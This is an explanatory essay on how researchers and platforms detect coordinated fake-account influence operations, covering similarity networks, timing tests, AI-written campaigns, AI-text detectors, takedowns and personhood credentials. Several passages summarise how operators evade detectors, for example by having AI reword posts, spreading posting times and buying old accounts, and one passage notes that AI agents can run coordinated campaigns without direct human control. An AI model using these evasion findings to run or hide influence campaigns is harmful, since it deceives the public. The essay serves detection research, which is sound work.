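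Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, set out a general form of the method that many researchers now use. It assumes that strangers act more or less independently online, so a surprising lack of independence suggests coordination. The method has five steps:

1. Choose a type of behaviour, such as sharing links, hashtags or phrases, or posting at certain times, and list what each account did.
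2. Give rare items more weight than popular ones, since thousands of strangers may share the same front-page story.
3. Calculate how similar each pair of accounts is.
4. Discard all but the strongest ties. In two of their Twitter studies, Pacheco and colleagues kept only the top 0.5 per cent.
5. Treat the accounts that the remaining ties connect as a possible coordinated group.

Suppose five accounts post during an election campaign. A, B and C belong to a covert operation, while D and E are fans of the same singer. Each item's weight is ln(5/n), where n is the number of accounts that shared it, so an item that all five shared has a weight of zero.

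| Item | Shared by | Weight | Weight squared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Election hashtag | A, B, C, D, E | 0 | 0 |
| National newspaper story | A, B, D, E | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| Link to an obscure news site | A, B, C | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| Unusual phrase about a candidate | B, C | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| Singer's new video | D, E | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| Fan club hashtag | D, E | 0.92 | 0.84 |

An account's total is the sum of the squared weights of everything it shared. A pair's shared total counts only the items that both accounts shared. A common measure, called cosine similarity, is then

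**similarity = shared total / √(first account's total × second account's total)**

A and B have the newspaper story and the obscure site in common, so their shared total is 0.05 + 0.26 = 0.31. A's own total is also 0.31 and B's is 1.15, which gives a similarity of 0.52. B and C score 0.98, and A and C score 0.45. No member of the operation scores above 0.07 with a fan. A, B and C form one group and D and E form another if the researcher keeps only ties above 0.4.

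The weights make a big difference. If every item counted equally, A would score 0.58 with the fan D, almost as much as the 0.67 it would score with C, because A and D both used the election hashtag and shared the newspaper story.

But the method also flags the fans. They score a perfect 1.00, higher than any pair in the operation, because they shared exactly the same things. The calculation doesn't take into account whether the people are real or who is paying them.

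One of the original studies looked for accounts that posted the same sequence of hashtags before the 2018 US midterm elections. The largest group on one day had 404 accounts, all using an app called Backfire Trump that tweeted at the president on its users' behalf after gun deaths. Pacheco and colleagues recommend that a person inspect every group, and they warn that genuine social movements coordinate their hashtags too. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2025) notes that researchers have had good results in detecting coordination but only limited success in telling whether it is authentic.

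### How much a cluster proves

Clustering software will find groups in almost any data, including random data, so Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026), in *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, asked whether accounts acted together more often than chance would explain. They mixed accounts from 26 known Twitter operations with ordinary accounts. For each pair of accounts that had acted on the same item, they measured the time between the two actions. They then randomised the timing 100 times and counted how often the gap was as short as the real one.

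Whether a match in timing looks suspicious depends on what the researcher counts as chance. Suppose two football fans repost a video of a goal within a minute of each other. If the researcher compares their reposts with random times from the months when the fans were active, the match looks suspicious. If the random times come from when everybody reposted that video, it probably doesn't. The second test is stricter, so it is less likely to flag the fans, but it also misses many real operations. It left no measurable signal in half of the combinations of operation and behaviour that the researchers tried.

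The researchers' best result came from reposts, with a median score of 0.62 on a scale where 1 means finding the whole operation and nobody else. The best of 20 earlier methods scored 0.39, though the two evaluations weren't quite equivalent. When the researchers pooled all seven kinds of behaviour, only 4 to 22 per cent of the accounts in a typical flagged group belonged to the operation, depending on how they defined chance. They also found an unusually dense group in nearly every case, whether or not it was the operation, so a picture of a dense cluster is poor evidence of an operation by itself.

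### What still works when AI writes the posts

Operators who copied and pasted posts were easy to find by their text. Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) tested what happens when a model rewrites every post. In *TeleTwin*, they added invented campaigns to real data from 195 Telegram channels that covered the wars in Gaza and Iran. Each fake channel posted up to four campaign messages a day, with ordinary material as cover. The scores below give the probability that a detector ranks a random campaign channel as more suspicious than a random ordinary one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

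| What the detector compares | Score on an easy campaign | Score after the operator adapts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identical text | 1.00 | 0.36–0.53 when AI rewords each post |
| Time of posting | 0.95–0.97 | 0.42–0.54 when posts are spread over six hours |
| Shared links | 1.00 | No useful signal without links |
| Similar meaning | 1.00 | 0.87–0.94 with one vague message a day |

Operators using AI can disguise the timing of their posts as easily as the wording. Comparing the meaning of posts works much better. This method found every campaign that posted four messages a day, even when half the channels wrote in Russian and half in English.

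The detector's scores overstate how well it finds quiet campaigns. Of the ten channels it ranked most suspicious, typically at most one belonged to the campaign. In the hardest case, to catch eight of the campaign's ten channels, it would also have to flag about 17 per cent of the ordinary ones, or roughly 30 channels. It wrongly flagged 27 per cent of channels aligned with Iran, 2 per cent of Palestinian and Arab channels, and no Israeli ones. A different detector, which compared wording during the June 2025 war, flagged five of the eight Israeli channels. The groups are small, but a platform that acted on such results automatically could punish one side of a conflict for quoting the same news agencies.

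Antonakaki and Ioannidis also ran the campaigns in a simulation where AI wrote the ordinary posts too. Every detector failed, because the simulated channels resembled one another about 40 times as much as real channels do. If people come to rely on the same few models for their posts, similar meaning may become weaker evidence of coordination on real platforms too.

Real operators are often less careful than simulated ones. *Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026) found campaigns that still depended on mass retweeting and copied text. Even operators who vary their wording have to obtain accounts and software, which can expose them. Doppelgänger's operators created most of their reposting accounts on one day, and dozens of the accounts that took Nvidia's side replied to the same former official.

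Shared software can connect separate campaigns. *Information Operations Exploit APIs to Manipulate Social Media* (Pote, Flammini and Menczer, 2026) examined the apps that posted for 43 operations Twitter had removed between 2018 and 2021. It found 48 apps whose names began with "erased" followed by a number. Accounts in otherwise unrelated campaigns, from Serbia to Saudi Arabia, had used them, often at the same time, so several clients were probably renting one service. Other operators gave their apps names that imitated real ones, such as "Twitter for I phone", and in one case replaced the letter O with an identical-looking Greek capital. Adding app data to a detector improved its results modestly but consistently.

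An account's age and history are also harder to fake than its posts. Katyal (2026), in *Account-history features for social bot detection*, reports that a detector using only these features scored 0.98 on an old set of 2,432 Twitter accounts, compared with 0.83 for one using text. Rewriting the bots' posts lowered the text score but not the account-history score, which doesn't depend on the wording of posts. But this was an easy test, because 46 per cent of the human accounts were verified and only 1 per cent of the bots were. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) warns that such benchmarks often inflate results, and recommends comparing bots with real people who post just as often. Operators can also get past a check on age by buying old accounts.

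Research on accounts run by AI agents is less developed. *TRACE-Bot* (2026) reports that such accounts often behave more regularly than people, with bursts of posts or replies at short intervals. The record of their actions therefore compresses into a smaller file, which a detector can measure. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) cites evidence that agents can reproduce the coordination patterns of real campaigns without direct human control. A similarity network might still find those agents, but it wouldn't show that a person had planned what they did.

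### Why AI-text detectors are weak evidence

AI-text detectors estimate whether a machine wrote a passage. In *When Detection Fails*, Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025) tested several on tweets about subjects such as abortion and Brexit. GPTZero, a commercial detector, was right about 94 per cent of the time when OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote from a simple description of a topic. After the researchers trained the model further on 2,000 real tweets, GPTZero's accuracy fell to 49 per cent, when guessing would score 50. Training each model in the study cost between 3 cents and $26.

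Human readers did little better. Their accuracy was 61 per cent for the ordinary model and 54 per cent for the retrained one.

Even a perfect detector would show only that a machine wrote the text. An exile may use a model to write in a second language, and residents objecting to a warehouse may use one to draft their comments. The detector would also miss a troll farm whose staff write everything themselves. Dawkins and colleagues therefore treat AI detection as one piece of evidence among several, and note that detectors may wrongly flag some groups of writers more often than others.

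### What only the platform can do

A social media company can check who logs in, from which devices and through which connections, which probably explains why Meta is more optimistic about detection than the academic studies. In August 2026 Meta said that every influence network in its latest report had used generative AI in some form, and that it had found them through behaviour, technical traces and links between accounts. Its conclusion that these methods still work is plausible, but it can only be based on the networks Meta caught.

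Meta can also remove the accounts, which an AI provider can't. According to its *Security* page, it tries to take down a whole network at once so that the operators can't continue with the remaining accounts. Removal doesn't always last. Doppelgänger's advertising on Meta's platforms stopped abruptly in late January 2026, returned in March, and now runs alongside several smaller campaigns by the same organisations. Meta acknowledges that disruption usually displaces such threats.

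A less drastic option is to limit how far a post spreads. An operator who loses an account knows to replace it, but may waste weeks on posts that have quietly stopped appearing in other people's feeds. But an honest user whom the platform limits by mistake may never find out, and so never appeal.

Platforms can also show where an account is based. X began labeling accounts by country in November 2025, but most of the accounts that Model Republic found defending Nvidia were labeled as American, usually with a warning that the label might be wrong. The warning may be more useful than the label for detecting coordinated accounts, although people in countries that block X also have good reason to hide their location.

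An Iranian network whose removal Meta announced in August 2026 would probably have passed a simple location check. Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026) describes fake American students, activists and graphic designers who supposedly lived in cities such as San Diego and Atlanta. The operators sent all their traffic through the United States and Canada. The network had only 35 accounts, but its memes drew about 79,400 followers on Instagram.

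Finally, platforms can make registration harder. In testimony published on openparliament.ca, a Meta representative said the company had disabled more than two billion fake accounts in one year, over 99 per cent of them before users reported them. Fake accounts are possible on that scale only because opening one costs so little, usually a few cents for phone verification. A significant fee would deter bulk registration, but also users who can't afford it.

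### Proof of personhood

A more ambitious way to limit fake accounts is to ask each user to prove that they are a person. In *Personhood credentials* (2024), Adler, Hitzig, Jain and colleagues proposed a digital credential that an issuer, such as a government, would give to each person only once. The holder could prove to a website that they had a valid credential without revealing their name. Each website would see a different pseudonym, so sites couldn't track a person by comparing records, but a site could recognise anyone trying to open a second account.

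This addresses the main problem with sockpuppets, which is that readers can't tell how many people are speaking. An operator with 100 personas would need 100 credentials. A ban would also last longer, because the banned person couldn't register again with just a new email address. Unlike a rule requiring real names, the system would let a dissident stay anonymous to readers and, if it worked as designed, to the platform.

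Someone still has to check that each person gets only one credential, which raises a privacy objection. A government that does this could keep records it promised not to keep, or refuse credentials to its critics. Biometric checks don't rely on state documents, but collecting biometric data creates a different risk. World, a company co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman, scans people's irises to check that no one signs up twice. Kenya suspended World's operations in 2023, and Spain's data protection authority ordered the company to stop collecting data there in 2024.

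Any strict credential requirement would also exclude some people, such as refugees without papers, disabled people who can't complete a biometric scan, and those who live far from the nearest office. A platform could let them post without a credential and show a badge on accounts that have one, but readers might then distrust everyone without a badge.

Rented identities are the hardest problem for this use. Suppose people rent out their credentials for $10 a month, an invented figure. An operator with 100 personas would pay $3,000 over 90 days, adding about a fifth to the cost of the AI-assisted campaign worked out earlier. That would inconvenience a state or an agency but hardly stop it. The cost would rise much faster for operations that use thousands of disposable accounts, especially if the people renting out credentials risked losing their own access. Credentials would not help against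 a real influencer who hides a sponsor.

I think they make more sense as an option for particular tasks, such as signing a petition or commenting on a proposed law, than as a condition for speaking online. The number of people matters in those cases, and officials can offer another way to take part.

### Takedown reports and outside research in 2026

Meta published threat reports every quarter until May 2025. Its next reports came out in December 2025, March 2026 and August 2026. In total, the company has traced 53 networks to Russia, 41 to Iran and 14 to China. In its filing under the EU's code on disinformation, Meta reported removing just one network that targeted European countries in the second half of 2025.

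The number of networks or accounts is a poor guide to reach. In August 2026, Meta described a network from France and Spain that had only 38 accounts and Pages, but its Pages had about 184,200 followers. The operators first attracted real people with patriotic advertisements that avoided politics, then posted political material. An Israeli influence-for-hire network had more than 1,200 accounts, but many existed mainly to post AI-written comments that made its main accounts look popular.

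Google usually publishes less detail. Its *TAG Bulletin* lists the channels and accounts it has closed, with a line or two on each campaign. In the second quarter of 2025, it reported removing more than 7,700 YouTube channels linked to China. Such entries show the scale of enforcement but don't let readers check how Google linked the channels.

Outside researchers used to do some of that checking, but several of the American institutions involved have since closed or shrunk. In 2024 Stanford let the contracts of key staff at its Internet Observatory lapse and ended the group's work on elections, though it denied that it was dismantling the observatory. The State Department's Global Engagement Center closed that December after Congress failed to extend its mandate. In February 2025 the Justice Department disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force. That April the State Department shut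 the Global Engagement Center's successor office, and the National Science Foundation began cancelling research grants on misinformation.

Republican critics argued that officials and researchers had used the fight against foreign influence to get lawful American speech removed. In June 2024 the Supreme Court dismissed a case about the government's contacts with platforms because the plaintiffs lacked standing, without deciding whether officials had gone too far. The critics' concern is legitimate, especially because detectors easily flag genuine groups. But closing the units removed people who could warn platforms about foreign operations, and it did not make the platforms' own decisions easier to check.

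The researchers who remain have less access to platform data. Pote and colleagues say X has made its data extremely expensive to access and removed the field that showed which app had posted a message, so nobody outside the company can repeat their study on current accounts. In August 2024, Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking public posts, and replaced it with a library that researchers must apply to use. The 26 operations in Iannucci and colleagues' test come from a collection of networks that Twitter had removed by 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

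The EU is trying to reverse this. Since October 2025, the Digital Services Act has let approved researchers request internal data from large platforms if they are studying risks to the EU. A team studying a campaign aimed only at Americans has no comparable right. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.
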